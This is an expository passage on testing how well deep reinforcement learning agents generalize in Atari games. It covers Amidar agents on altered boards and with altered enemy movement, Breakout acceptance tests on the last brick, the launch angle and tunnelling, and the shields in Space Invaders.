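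Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) developed this idea into "relay evaluation" in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* and applied it to 160 agents that controlled simulated robots. PPO agents failed on a humanoid robot in 3.9 percent of ordinary tests, usually by letting it fall. When they took over from other PPO agents mid-run, they failed 81.6 percent of the time. The agents had trained with the same algorithm and differed only in their random seeds, but each had learned to balance the robot in its own posture and often couldn't recover from another agent's. The same test on a four-legged robot, which is harder to knock over, produced failures only 3.5 percent of the time. How severely off-policy states test an agent therefore depends on the task.

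### Producing unreachable states

An agent can't get to an unreachable state by playing, so the experimenter has to change the game. Witty and colleagues built Intervenidar partly for this purpose, and it let them start an agent on a board that no Amidar player has faced.

The experimenter needs to be able to edit the game's state, which doesn't always require rewriting the game. HackAtari can produce some unreachable states in the original games by editing their memory. In Kangaroo, for example, it can stop the monkeys from appearing. But Delfosse and colleagues note that such edits mostly disable parts of a game.

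### The argument from unreachable states

When an agent fails in an edited state, Witty and colleagues take this as evidence against the generality of what it has learned. Laid out in steps, their argument runs:

1. The altered state is valid under the rules of the game.
2. It differs only slightly from states the agent handles well.
3. A general policy would handle it too.
4. The agent doesn't, so its policy is not general.

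The leading example is an Amidar game that starts with one of the 88 segments already filled. A trained agent collected about a tenth of its usual reward in this game.

The first premise is secure for this example because Amidar's rules cover every combination of filled segments, and play continues normally from the altered board. It is less secure when Witty and colleagues add a new stretch of track. They say that the transition function implicitly determines which states exist, but whoever rewrites the game writes that function. Intervenidar lets the track layout vary, so a board with an extra segment is a valid state of Intervenidar, but it is debatable whether that board is also a valid state of Amidar or a new level. Edits that only rearrange what the original game already contains avoid this problem.

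The second premise needs a measure of difference. Counting the changed variables is easy but unreliable, because moving one enemy by two tiles may be harmless or may put it on top of the player. Counting changed pixels has the same flaw. Witty and colleagues compared the activity of the network's last layer in test states with its activity in training states, and found that agents did worse when the two were further apart. They didn't define a general measure of distance between game states.

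That finding helps explain the failures but can't support the second premise. A brittle network may represent a nearly identical board as far from anything in its training data. If we used the network's representation to measure the size of an edit, the premise would be false in exactly the cases where the agent fails. The measure has to come from the game, and a reasonable one is how much the edit changes the best move or the attainable reward. By that standard, filling a distant segment is a small change, while moving an enemy next to the player is a large one.

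The third premise is that a policy general enough to handle such states is possible. In response to doubts about this, Witty and colleagues cite *Schema Networks* (Kansky and colleagues, 2017), which showed that reinforcement learning with a suitable representation can extrapolate well under similar conditions. They concede that nobody had yet shown this for deep reinforcement learning agents that learn from pixels.

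In a small experiment, Weltevrede and colleagues later trained agents to move to the centre of a cross in four tasks, each with its own starting point and background colour. On the best path in each task, an agent can tell the correct move from the colour alone. Ordinary PPO agents learned all four tasks but didn't reliably succeed with a white background, which they could never have seen in training. Other PPO agents began each training episode with up to eight random moves, so they saw every colour paired with several different correct moves. These agents did much better with the white background.

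Those agents had at least seen the background vary. An ordinary Amidar agent sees only one track layout and one opening board, and nothing in its training indicates which features of the opening could have been different. Its failure on an altered board still shows that its policy isn't general, but the failure may be partly due to its training rather than the learning algorithm.

### States the agent will never meet

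One objection is that mistakes in states an agent will never meet don't matter. Foley and colleagues conceded this for agents that stay in their training game. Weltevrede and colleagues go further, writing that once such an agent plays optimally along its own path, learning to do well elsewhere is wasted effort and may use up part of the network's limited capacity.

Witty and colleagues reply that real applications have so many possible states that an agent is likely to meet new ones once it is in use, such as when a self-driving car trained on ordinary road surfaces has to drive on a newly paved one. They add that "unreachable" states are unreachable only from the training environment's starting states. If someone changes where the game begins, states that no policy could reach before may turn up in every game.

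The other reply is that researchers who watch an agent play well are tempted to credit it with a deep understanding of the game, and Witty and colleagues want to test that claim. A failure on an altered board is evidence against it, even though the agent's ordinary score stays the same.

The objection is much weaker against off-policy tests. An agent in use could end up in an off-policy state after a single mistake or unlucky random event, so failing there is a practical defect as well as evidence of a narrow policy. Success in an unreachable state is more impressive, because the agent can't have practised there.

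### When the best possible result is unknown

The definitions compare an agent with the best possible policy, but in most games nobody knows what that policy would achieve. A low TAR in an altered state could mean that the agent played badly or that little reward was available from that state.

Lan and colleagues deal with this by testing only what they call controllable states, from which a good result is known to be possible. They take each state from another agent's successful run, and the rest of that run shows what was achievable. The agents that supplied the humanoid states failed from them less than 4 percent of the time. But this method can't test unreachable states, because it uses only states that some agent has reached by playing.

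Witty and colleagues offer two partial solutions for states whose best possible value is unknown. That value is the same for every agent, so a researcher can start two agents from the same state and compare their TAR. A researcher can also compare an agent with the "benchmark agents" that Witty and colleagues trained on the altered boards.

A benchmark agent can establish failure but not success. Its average return $v_{\text{BM}}(s)$ can't exceed the best possible value $v^*(s)$, so

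$$v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) \;\geq\; v_{\text{BM}}(s) - v_\pi(s)$$

If the agent under test falls short of the benchmark by more than $\beta$, it must also fall short of the optimum by more than $\beta$, so it fails the definition. If it matches the benchmark, both agents may still be far from the optimum. If the benchmark agent also does badly, the researcher can't tell whether the altered game is hard or the training algorithm is weak.

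## Amidar agents started from altered boards and facing altered enemies

When Witty and colleagues filled in one of Amidar's 88 segments before a game, a trained agent collected only about a tenth of its usual reward, although the player and enemies started in their usual places. This test was part of a larger set in Intervenidar that covered five kinds of altered board, three kinds of off-policy start and several changes to training that might have made the agent less brittle. Tosch and colleagues later used Toybox to change how Amidar's enemies move.

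### The agent and its training

The agent was a DQN with a dueling network, double Q-learning and prioritized replay. The same combination had set a new record across 57 Atari games in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015).

The dueling network is designed for situations in which the choice of action hardly matters. In the racing game Enduro, for example, steering left or right makes a difference only when another car is close. The network therefore splits near its output into two branches. One estimates how good the state is, $V(s)$, and the other estimates how each action compares with the rest, $A(s,a)$. With $n$ available actions, the network combines the two into Q-values as follows:

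$$\hat q(s,a) = V(s) + \Big(A(s,a) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')\Big)$$

Every training step then updates $V$, whichever action the agent took, which helps the network learn the values of states.

Double Q-learning corrects a bias in DQN, whose training target includes the largest estimated Q-value in the next state. If two actions are both worth 5 and the network rates them at 4 and 6, the target uses the 6, so random errors push the estimates upward. DQN computes this target with an older, frozen copy of the network, whose weights are $\theta^-$. Double Q-learning has the current network, with weights $\theta$, choose the action, and uses the frozen copy only to estimate what that action is worth:

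$$y = r + \gamma\, \hat q\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} \hat q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

With prioritized replay, the algorithm trains more often on stored steps for which the network's estimate was far from the target.

Witty and colleagues trained the agent from pixels, using a public implementation and the settings of the original DQN work. Its reward stopped improving after about 50 million actions. The ALE offers ten actions in Amidar, but the agent had only five, all for movement, so it apparently couldn't jump. Any gain in score counted as a reward of 1, so the agent directly lost very little reward when the experimenters filled a segment in advance.

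### The altered boards

The table lists the five kinds of altered board. The last column gives the average reward of the benchmark agent trained on each kind, as a percentage of what the original agent (the "baseline") earned in the ordinary game.

| Condition | Change | Benchmark agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Segment added | One new vertical segment at a random place | 94% |
| Enemy shifted | One random enemy moved 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
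| Enemies removed | One to four of the five enemies, chosen at random | 14% |
| Segments filled | One to four segments, none adjacent to another | 77% |
| Random start | Player on a random free tile, with at least one tile between it and any enemy | 90% |

The baseline agent did worst with filled segments and random starts. The researchers watched these games and saw that the player mostly stood still and often died before crossing a single segment.

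It is strange that a filled segment elsewhere on the board makes the player stop. Part of the explanation may be that Q-networks often give almost equal estimates for different actions in the same state, as Wang and colleagues describe. In a network trained with double Q-learning on the submarine game Seaquest, the average value of a state was about 15, but the average gap between the best and second-best actions was only about 0.04. A small error can therefore change which action ranks highest. Wang and colleagues were concerned with noise during training, which they argued the dueling network withstands, but a slightly unfamiliar image could presumably change the choice too. Once the player has stopped, the next image looks much like the last, so the agent will probably stand still again.

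The off-policy tests started the agent from positions that random moves, human players or other agents had produced after 100 to 900 steps. In the sample games that Witty and colleagues plot, the agent survived longer in these tests than on the altered boards and overestimated its future reward by less. The off-policy games are longer partly because their length includes the steps survived before the agent took over, but this doesn't affect the difference in overestimation.

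### Forecasts that stayed too high

In ordinary games the agent's value estimates had small errors, about equally above and below zero. In the off-policy and altered conditions the agent consistently overestimated future reward. Double Q-learning is meant to reduce overestimation, but it can only correct estimates for states that come up in training.

Witty and colleagues also found a strong negative correlation between reward (TAR) and value estimate error (VEE), so the agent overestimated most where it played worst. They concluded that the agent's ability to choose good actions is related to its ability to judge how good a state is. This doesn't follow, because a low return raises VEE by itself. VEE is the forecast minus the return, so an agent that forecasts 12 on every board has an error of 2 where it earns 10 and an error of 11 where it earns 1, even though its judgement is equally poor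 in both cases. They also divided each condition's VEE by its TAR before plotting it, which exaggerates the error wherever reward is low. The results do show that the agent's forecasts didn't fall as much as its returns did, so they were no use as a warning that it was about to fail.

The network's internal activity might have given a better warning. In the conditions where the agent did worst, including filled segments and random starts, the activity of the network's last layer differed most from its activity in training. The researchers took this to mean that the agent doesn't "recognize" these states. With filled segments, the network apparently represents a minor change as a major one. The agent could instead have failed because the network represented two boards as nearly the same when they call for different moves. But the link between unfamiliar activity and poor play comes from comparing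 only five conditions, and it doesn't show that the activity caused the agent to fail.

### How much reward was there to collect?

The same algorithm could learn to do well in the two conditions where the baseline agent did worst. A benchmark agent trained on boards with filled segments earned 77 percent of the baseline's usual reward, and one trained with random starts earned 90 percent. These results largely rule out the possibility that the baseline earned less in these conditions only because less reward was available.

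Filling a segment of the Amidar board in advance doesn't change how the player moves or where the enemies are at any moment. If the baseline agent's moves from an ordinary game were replayed on the altered board, the player would follow the same route, survive just as long, and miss only the reward that depended on the segments already filled. An agent that replayed those moves without looking at the screen would have done far better than the trained agent did.

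The trained agent was therefore responding to the screen, not just replaying a memorized list of moves. It responded even to details that should have made little difference to its play, which is the subtler dependence that sticky actions can't detect.

The 14 percent for removed enemies is harder to understand, since a game with fewer enemies should be easier. Intervenidar's enemies follow a fixed timetable by default and don't react to the player, so removing one can't send another into the player's path. Here too, replaying the recorded moves would fill at least as many segments as in an ordinary game, so the benchmark agent's low score must come from a failure in training rather than a lack of segments it could safely fill.

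Witty and colleagues don't explain what went wrong. They describe training one benchmark agent per condition, and a single run can fail for no obvious reason. When Tosch and colleagues trained ten ACKTR agents on Breakout that differed only in their random seeds, one averaged less than 2 points. The changing number of enemies may also have made this condition harder to learn.

Whatever the cause, the benchmark is useless as a standard for this condition, because an agent could match it and still miss most of the available reward. The baseline agent's low score is still a failure, since it could have earned about its usual reward by playing as usual. But the low benchmark leaves open whether this algorithm can learn to cope with missing enemies at all, so a low score here might reflect a weakness in the algorithm itself. For filled segments and random starts, the benchmarks show that the algorithm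 can cope when trained differently.

The replay argument doesn't work for a shifted enemy, because that enemy may catch the player on the player's usual route. The benchmark's 74 percent is the best available evidence of what an agent can earn in that condition.

### The same weakness in the original game

All of these results come from Intervenidar, a rewrite of Amidar. In *Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the workshop version of the study, Witty, Lee and colleagues call it a "nearly faithful replica" of the original. A reader might still suspect that the rewrite contributed to the agent's failures.

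The results of Wang and colleagues make this unlikely, at least for off-policy states. They tested the same kind of agent on the original Amidar in the ALE. The agent averaged 2,297 points when each game began normally, apart from up to 30 steps in which the player did nothing. It averaged 238 when it took over from positions in a human expert's games. Many points were still available from those positions, since the human score was 1,540 from them and 1,720 from a normal start. The four other DQN variants in the comparison scored between 978 and 2,355 from normal starts and between 129 and 179 from the expert's positions.

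The same data show that Amidar is an extreme case. From human starts, the agent kept 10 percent of its usual score in Amidar, compared with 30 percent in Ms. Pac-Man, another maze game with roaming enemies, 59 percent in Space Invaders and 97 percent in Breakout. A study of Breakout alone might have made the same algorithm look much better, so the size of the failures in Intervenidar is a poor guide to other games. Human starts also can't produce the unreachable boards on which Intervenidar's agent did worst.

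### Attempts to train a sturdier agent

In other kinds of machine learning, researchers reduce overfitting by using more data, more varied data or a smaller model. Witty and colleagues tried an equivalent of each.

To test how the amount of training data affects generalization, the researchers saved copies of the agent after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions and compared them with the finished agent. More training raised the agent's reward in ordinary games but slightly lowered its ability to generalize. The cause of this drop is unclear, because an agent that trains longer also sees a different mix of states as its policy changes.

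The researchers shrank the network in three ways: halving its fully connected layers, which combine the results of the pattern detectors; halving the number of pattern detectors in each layer; and removing one of the three pattern-detecting layers. Halving the fully connected layers helped most across the altered boards. Removing a pattern-detecting layer also helped, especially against altered enemies.

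More varied training experience made the biggest difference. One agent began each training game with 30 random actions and another with 50. The agent with 50 beat the baseline in every condition, and scored almost twice as much from human starts and on all five kinds of altered board. With a shifted enemy, it scored close to the benchmark agent trained on that condition.

The random opening probably helps because it varies where the enemies are relative to the player. In an ordinary training game, an agent that plays its usual route always meets the same enemies in the same places. After a random opening, the enemies are up to 50 steps further along when the player sets out, and the player may start from somewhere else, so the agent can't rely on meeting them at the same points. This would also explain why it did so well with a shifted enemy, which changes their relative positions by up to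 20 steps. However, random moves can't fill a distant segment before play begins, and an agent whose reward doubled from 10 to 20 percent of its usual level would still be failing.

Weltevrede and colleagues later developed this remedy further, though they didn't test it on Amidar. They begin each training episode with an exploration phase of random length, in which a separate policy seeks out new situations and ignores the reward. The agent then takes over and learns only from what follows. They discard the exploration steps because the agent would often learn wrong values from them. A step's training target depends on the estimated value of the next state, and that estimate is mostly a guess if the agent has rarely played on from there.

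Weltevrede and colleagues tested the method in their four-room grid, with 200 training layouts and 200 unreachable test layouts. It improved the test results of both DQN and PPO agents. Agents that kept exploring throughout training saw more of the environment but generalized less well, and their value estimates were less accurate. This suggests that variety helps most when the agent also learns what the new situations are worth. In an earlier version of the work, however, they had mixed results on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. They suspected that the exploration phase had not led to interesting enough starting points.

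Lan and colleagues trained their simulated robots differently. They sometimes reset the environment to a state the agent had already visited, chosen with the help of its Q-values, and had the agent continue from there. In most settings, agents trained this way failed less than a third as often when taking over from other agents, with no loss in ordinary performance. The ALE's commands for saving and restoring a game might make something similar possible on Atari.

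### Retraining for new enemies

Witty and colleagues also tested whether the agents that generalized better had learned a more useful representation of the game. They froze each network's pattern-detecting layers and retrained its fully connected layers for 25 million steps in a version of Amidar where enemies chose their direction based on the track around them instead of following a timetable. If the frozen layers already picked out the player, enemies and track in a useful form, the fully connected layers should be able to learn a new policy from their output.

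The agents with random openings, which had done best on the altered boards, were not consistently better at this. The researchers point out that this result contradicts findings in computer vision, where networks that generalize well also tend to have representations that transfer well.

One possible explanation is that the random openings mainly changed the fully connected layers, which learn how to act on the patterns. Retraining would then overwrite most of the benefit. The experiment can't confirm this, but it shows that coping with altered boards and adapting to new rules are different abilities in these agents, so researchers can't infer one from the other.

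Witty and colleagues published a journal version of the study in *Applied AI Letters* in November 2021, with Kaleigh Clary as an additional author. Its abstract now states that the analyses focus on DQNs, but still concludes that the results call into question how far these networks learn general representations. The addition fairly limits the claim, since all of the agents in the 2018 experiments were DQNs.

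### Why a moved enemy snaps back

Tosch and colleagues used an A2C agent for their main test on Amidar, and they asked a narrower question: has the agent learned to avoid enemies? They couldn't simply put an enemy in the player's path, because of the table of positions that the original game's enemies apparently follow. If $x_t$ is an enemy's position at frame $t$, then

$$x_{t+1} = \text{table}[t+1]$$

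The enemy's current position doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If an experimenter moves an enemy next to the player at frame 200, the agent sees it there for that frame. The game then reads entry 201 and puts the enemy back on its usual route.

If the enemy follows a rule, its next position depends on where it is now:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \text{board})$$

After the experimenter moves an enemy, it continues from its new position. An enemy shifted $n$ steps ahead along its own route can still use the table, because it moves to $\text{table}[t+1+n]$ and stays $n$ steps ahead of its original schedule for the rest of the game.

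### Four ways for the enemies to move

Tosch and colleagues took an agent that had trained with the table and tested it under four movement rules:

- Under the table, the enemies follow the same fixed loops as in training.
- Under "Amidar movement", the rule that the original game supposedly uses, each enemy travels on a diagonal course. It reverses its vertical direction at the top or bottom of the board and its horizontal direction at the left or right edge.
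- Under the random rule, each enemy picks a random direction at every junction.
- Under the chasing rule, the enemies turn at random until they see the player and then pursue it.

The experiments tested each rule with the enemies starting in their usual places or close to the player, and with the jump action enabled or disabled, for 16 combinations in all. For the usual starting places with jumping enabled, they also compared 30 trained agents, ten each from A2C, ACKTR and PPO.

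With the usual starting positions, the agent progressed easily at first under every rule because the enemies started far away. It had fewer chances to score as they closed in. Disabling the jump made little difference in this setting.

When the enemies started close to the player, the agent at first seemed to do surprisingly well. The researchers then found that it was using up its jumps at the beginning of the game to get past the enemies. With the jump disabled, the player died quickly under all three of the new rules. It didn't die quickly when the enemies followed the table, but we can learn little from this, because those enemies don't stay where the experimenter puts them.

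### Avoiding enemies or knowing their routes

Tosch and colleagues concluded that agents "had not necessarily learned to avoid enemies so much as memorize their observed paths." Their evidence gives more support for doubting that the agents learned to avoid enemies than for concluding that they memorized paths.

An agent that can reliably avoid enemies should still avoid them when they take unfamiliar routes, at least while it has room to escape. The quick deaths are therefore what we would expect from an agent without this skill. But they came in the hardest version of the test, with five enemies close by and no way to jump over them. The researchers didn't train an agent under the new rules for comparison or have people play from the same positions, so we don't know how long a competent player could have survived.

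It is also unclear why the agent jumped. It may have learned to jump when enemies are close, or it may use up its jumps at the start of every game, a habit that happened to help here. Comparing how often it jumped early on with enemies near and far would separate these explanations, but Tosch and colleagues don't report that comparison. They say they designed their tests to demonstrate what Toybox can do, not to pursue a particular research question.

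It is also unclear whether the agent had memorized the enemies' routes. It might instead have learned a route of its own that is safe when the enemies move as usual, without tracking them at all. Both kinds of agent would do well in training and could do worse when the enemies moved differently.

The Intervenidar results are some evidence against the idea that agents ignore the enemies, although they come from DQN agents and not from A2C. An agent that ignored enemies would play as usual when some were removed, and would be safer. But in the sample games that Witty and colleagues plot, altered boards led to shorter games, including boards with enemies removed. The enemies therefore seem to affect what the agent does, but not in the way they would if it were avoiding them. The agent may use their positions to track time, since in the ordinary game these reveal how much time has passed, or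 any unfamiliar screen may disrupt its play. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations.

Atrey and colleagues used saliency maps to measure how strongly the image of each enemy affected an A2C agent's output. If the agent watches for nearby enemies, an enemy should affect the output more as it gets closer. They moved enemies towards and away from the player in Toybox and found that distance had almost no effect. A table of positions doesn't prevent this test, because the test needs only the frame in which the enemy has moved. The result fits the view that the agent hadn't learned to watch for nearby danger, but it depends on saliency maps, which they consider unreliable as explanations of behaviour.

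A more direct test would change as little as possible. The experimenter would keep the usual board, give one enemy a rule that keeps it still, and place it on the route the player is about to take, with a side track free. An agent that avoids enemies should take the side track. The experimenter would measure the player's next few moves instead of its final score, so it wouldn't matter whether the rest of the game had become harder.

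## Testing claims about strategy in Breakout and Space Invaders

Putting a motionless enemy in an Amidar player's path would test one specific claim about the agent. Foley and colleagues had already run tests of this kind on Breakout agents in 2018, using an idea from software engineering.

### Requirements instead of scores

When a company orders a piece of software, it often lists what the program must do and accepts delivery only after checking each item. Engineers call these checks acceptance tests. Foley and colleagues proposed doing the same with trained agents: write down what a competent agent should do in a particular situation, build that situation, and keep only the agents that do it. Each such statement is a behavioural requirement. They wrote three for Breakout:

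- The agent quickly removes any brick that is the only one left.
- The agent hits the ball whatever direction it starts in.
- The agent quickly opens tunnels to the ceiling.

A held-out test score measures how often a model is right, but it mostly reflects common situations, so a model can score well while lacking a particular skill. In an acceptance test, researchers choose situations that reveal whether an agent has a skill, even if those situations are rare. The result applies to the trained agent they tested, not to the algorithm that produced it.

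Foley and colleagues found few counterparts in reinforcement learning to the other kinds of test that software engineers use. The closest thing to a unit test, which checks one small component in isolation, was training an agent on a toy problem such as GridWorld. They knew of no common practice equivalent to regression testing, which checks that a change to a program has not broken something that used to work. They thought companies probably ran acceptance tests on their models but published little about them.

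To test a requirement, the experimenter has to specify a starting state, an event that counts as success and a time limit for the agent. The three Breakout requirements leave the time limit vague, since "quickly" could mean two seconds or twenty. The researchers compared how long the agent took with different bricks but didn't set a threshold in advance, so their verdicts depend partly on judgement.

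### Two agents, one life, four minutes

Foley and colleagues trained two agents on Toybox's Breakout with PPO, using the default settings of a public implementation. One trained for 10 million steps and averaged 407 points (standard deviation 86). The other trained for 50 million steps and averaged 777 points (standard deviation 154). Each wall is worth 432 points, so the first agent's average score was just short of clearing one wall, and the second agent's was well into a second wall.

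In every test the agent had one life, a single wall and the equivalent of four minutes of human play. It failed if it lost the ball or ran out of time. The agents choose their actions partly at random, so the researchers ran 30 trials per condition. Thirty trials are enough to find large differences but not occasional failures, because an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time would pass all 30 about 4 percent of the time.

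### The last brick

The wall in Breakout has six rows of 18 bricks. For the first requirement, the researchers deleted all the bricks but one, let the agent play, and recorded how many steps it took to hit the remaining brick. They repeated this for each of the 108 bricks. Every successful player eventually faces this situation, and someone who understands how the ball bounces should be able to handle it.

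The agents took a median of about 20 steps to remove some bricks and about 400 to remove others. If a step is one decision lasting four frames, as is usual, these times range from just over one second to nearly half a minute. The agent with more training removed many more of the bricks quickly, but its slowest bricks took as long as the other agent's. Foley and colleagues found no obvious pattern, although they had expected symmetry, with a brick on the left taking about as long as its mirror image on the right. They concluded that the agents were not especially good at aiming at a final brick.

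They offered several explanations. The agents might be quick to hit the bricks that had often been left until last in training. They might have memorized a sequence of actions. Or they might have learned only to keep the ball in play, without aiming it, so that the last brick disappears when the ball happens to hit it.

It would help to compare the agents with a simple scripted paddle that always returns the ball but ignores the bricks. The script's times would show how long each brick lasts when the paddle isn't aiming. If the agents were no faster than the script, there would be no reason to think they were aiming. Neither Toybox paper reports such a comparison. Foley and colleagues also don't report how many trials ended in failure, or how those trials count towards the medians.

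### A ball launched in an unfamiliar direction

To test the second requirement, the researchers varied the ball's launch angle and recorded the agent's score from a single life. Tosch and colleagues, who reported the test again in 2019, write that they changed the angle in steps of 5 degrees, which gives 72 directions. The agents had seen only a few of these at the start of a training game. Some of the others may be impossible in the original Breakout, which allows a limited set of angles.

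Foley and colleagues expected the agents to struggle, but they mostly didn't. Scores varied a lot from trial to trial, but for every direction that wasn't horizontal, the agent with 50 million steps of training cleared the whole wall at least once in 30 attempts. The best of 30 is a lenient measure, because it shows what the agent can do, not what it usually does. Even so, the result clearly favours the agents, and Tosch and colleagues called it a powerful recommendation for the algorithm that trained them.

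The agent caught balls coming from dozens of different directions. It could not have done this by memorizing a fixed sequence of paddle movements, which rules out one of the explanations for the last-brick results.

In Amidar, by contrast, filling one segment reduced a DQN agent's reward by about nine tenths. The algorithms differ, but the games probably matter too. A Breakout ball follows many different paths in ordinary play, so an agent gets varied practice at catching it, whereas Amidar's enemies repeat the same loops in every game. The launch test is also easy, because the ball may be back on an ordinary path after one return. It therefore mainly shows that the agent can make the first catch from an unfamiliar direction, which is all the requirement covered.

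Neither agent scored any points when the ball started out moving horizontally, but this doesn't show a weakness in either one, because zero is the best possible score from that state. Breakout has no gravity, so the ball bounces between the side walls forever and never comes near the bricks or the paddle.

The vertical launches did expose a weakness, mostly in the agent with more training. It sometimes kept the ball in the middle of the board, hitting it repeatedly with the exact centre of the paddle and making no progress. Presumably the ball had already cleared the bricks directly above and was bouncing off the ceiling and back through the gap. A person would soon get bored and move the paddle slightly to one side. The agent never loses the ball in this loop and sees nearly the same images each time, so its actions are unlikely to change. Longer training may make this worse if it makes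 the agent's choices less random, because a stray movement would break the loop.

Agents can get stuck like this in the original game as well. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) found that a DQN agent playing Breakout in the ALE kept returning to states with only a few bricks left, while the ball bounced in a fixed pattern without hitting any of them. So the loops are unlikely to be a quirk of Toybox or of PPO.

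### From a remark about tunnels to a test

The third requirement tests the claim, made in a 2015 *Nature* paper, that DQN had learned to dig tunnels. In *From Pixels to Actions*, a blog post about the work, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), who co-wrote the paper, said that DQN had come up with "surprisingly far-sighted strategies". Their example was an agent that first dug a tunnel at one end of the wall so that the ball could knock out bricks from behind. Others built on the idea. For example, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) concluded from saliency maps in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that their agent could enter a "tunneling mode" from one frame to the next.

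Watching an agent play Breakout can't show whether it pursues tunnels, because an agent that always sends the ball to the same spot will also dig one. To distinguish the two, an experimenter can give the agent a board with a nearly finished tunnel somewhere else. Only an agent that pursues tunnels should start aiming there.

Foley and colleagues built those boards by clearing all but one brick from a column and leaving the other 17 columns intact. They then measured how long the agent took to remove that brick. As before, they did this for every brick in the wall.

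A made-up example shows why an agent that maximizes reward should want to finish the tunnel. Suppose that each brick counts as 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and ordinary play removes a brick every 30 steps. Ignoring the fact that the bricks eventually run out, the value of carrying on like this is

$$\frac{0.99^{29}}{1-0.99^{30}} \approx 2.9$$

Now suppose the ball has just got above the wall, where it will remove ten bricks at intervals of three steps before ordinary play resumes. The value is then

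$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} 0.99^{3k-1} + 0.99^{30}\times 2.9 \approx 10.7$$

The agent would gain a lot by opening the tunnel, even if that took several attempts. Zahavy and colleagues make the same point about discounting and add that the agent can't lose the ball while it is above the bricks.

The two agents hit the ball to predictable places whatever the layout of the board. The agent trained for 10 million steps favoured the right side of the screen, and the one trained for 50 million favoured the centre column. Median times to hit the remaining brick ranged from 17 to 400 steps. Foley and colleagues were comfortable rejecting the idea that the agents could quickly exploit a tunnel anywhere on the board.

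Tosch and colleagues reported that a PPO agent trained for 50 million steps cleared one column near the centre very quickly, and the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left a little more slowly. The other bricks took about the same time as each other to clear. The researchers argued that if the agent could build tunnels, its clearing times should be symmetrical along one or both axes of the wall.

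Symmetry is a useful standard because it needs no expert player for comparison. An ideal player should take about as long to hit a brick on the far left as its mirror image on the far right, unless the launch favours one side. The same reasoning doesn't work from top to bottom, because even a perfect player would take longer to hit a brick at the top of an otherwise empty column than one at the bottom. The bottom brick is exposed, but the top one lies at the end of a shaft one brick wide, and only a nearly vertical ball can reach it from below.

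The researchers' colour scale also hides some of the variation in the times. They coloured each brick by the reciprocal of its median time, so the fastest brick, at 17 steps, has a value of about 0.059. Bricks that take 200 and 400 steps have values of 0.005 and 0.0025, which look almost the same on that scale even though one took twice as long. The chart therefore shows the favoured column clearly, but makes it hard to tell whether the agent treated the other columns alike.

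### What a missed brick can refute

"The agent has learned to tunnel" could mean several things, and the test bears on them differently.

For the two PPO agents, the test is strong evidence against the most ambitious claim about tunnelling, that an agent recognizes an opportunity for a tunnel wherever it appears and works towards it. Each agent kept sending the ball to its favoured place even when a tunnel somewhere else was nearly finished.

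A modest reading of the claim is that the agent has learned to open a tunnel in one particular place, and does so because this leads to a lot of reward. The test doesn't refute this reading, which may describe all that the original observers saw. Kumaran and Hassabis mentioned a tunnel at one end of the wall, and the DQN agent that Zahavy and colleagues studied always dug on the left. In their introduction, Foley and colleagues likewise say that their agents are only good at making one specific tunnel.

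Zahavy and colleagues have the most detailed evidence that such a habit can involve some foresight. They recorded the activity of the network's last layer in 120,000 game states and grouped states that produced similar activity. Once the agent entered the group in which it was digging on the left, it stayed there until the tunnel was complete. Its estimate of future reward rose gradually as fewer bricks blocked the tunnel, and was highest when the last one was destroyed. The network had evidently learned that a nearly finished tunnel on the left leads to a high reward. But an agent that digs there in every game would learn this from experience, because a burst of reward always follows. The estimates don't show that the agent would also predict a high reward from a tunnel on the right.

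*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* suggests yet another possibility.

This 2019 paper speculates that an agent may have no concept of a tunnel and may just keep hitting the ball where earlier hits have already made a gap, which would look like deliberate tunnelling. But an agent that did this should also aim for the large gap in each of the edited boards, so the Toybox results count against this explanation too, at least for these two agents.

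Poor aim is harder to rule out. In the last-brick test, both agents could take hundreds of steps to hit some bricks even with nothing else to aim at. If an agent can't reliably send the ball to the far left, its failure to finish a tunnel there is weak evidence of whether it would benefit from one. A better test would compare how often the ball goes to a given column when the column is full and when only one brick remains in it. An agent that favours tunnels should hit the column more often in the second case, even if its aim is poor. The researchers remark that agents hit the same places regardless of the layout, which suggests that these two wouldn't hit it more often, but they base this on watching the agents play and give no figures.

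The test also doesn't check whether an agent uses a tunnel once it is open, which is the most basic part of the strategy. In every edited board, one brick still blocked the way. An agent might ignore half-built tunnels and yet send the ball through any open gap. An experimenter could check this by removing each of the 18 columns in turn and measuring how soon the ball gets above the wall. The scripted paddle would again show how often this happens by luck. Toybox makes such a test easy to write. JAXtari's ready-made alterations for Breakout don't change the brick layout, so Delfosse and colleagues haven't yet tested agents on anything similar.

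### How far two agents can go

One counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. If someone claims that any agent with a high score in Breakout must have learned to exploit tunnels wherever they appear, an agent that scores 777 but doesn't do this is a counterexample. Tosch and colleagues had this use in mind when they described intervention tests as a kind of existence proof for how an agent behaves under altered conditions.

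The two agents favoured different places, which suggests that each had picked up its own habit in training. If both had favoured the same column, the game itself might have been the reason, for instance if the ball's usual launch makes that column easy to hit.

We can't tell from these tests how common such habits are, because the 30 trials per condition measure how much one agent's results vary from game to game, not how much agents differ from each other. Separate training runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different players, so we also can't attribute the differences between the two agents to the amount of training. The agent with 50 million steps might have preferred the centre because it trained for longer or because of chance events early on. Tosch and colleagues trained ten PPO agents on Breakout for their 2019 paper but reported the tunnel test for only one. Its favoured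 column and range of times match those of the 2018 agent with the same amount of training, so it may well be the same agent rather than an independent replication.

Neither agent used DQN, the algorithm that prompted the claim. A DQN agent might do better on the edited boards, but Zahavy and colleagues saw theirs dig only on the left, which gives no particular reason to expect that. The lack of a DQN agent is a problem only for researchers who want to draw conclusions about deep reinforcement learning in general, since the purpose of an acceptance test is to decide whether to use a particular agent.

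### Shields in Space Invaders

Tosch and colleagues applied the same approach to the three shields in Space Invaders. If an agent uses the shields for protection, removing two of them should make it spend more time beneath the third. The researchers tested this with each shield in turn. For comparison, they also let the agent play for a fixed time with all three shields and with none.

The researchers recorded the agent's horizontal position at every step, as well as its score. The agent kept to its preferred places in all five conditions. It didn't shift toward the shield when only one remained, and it didn't move elsewhere when there were none.

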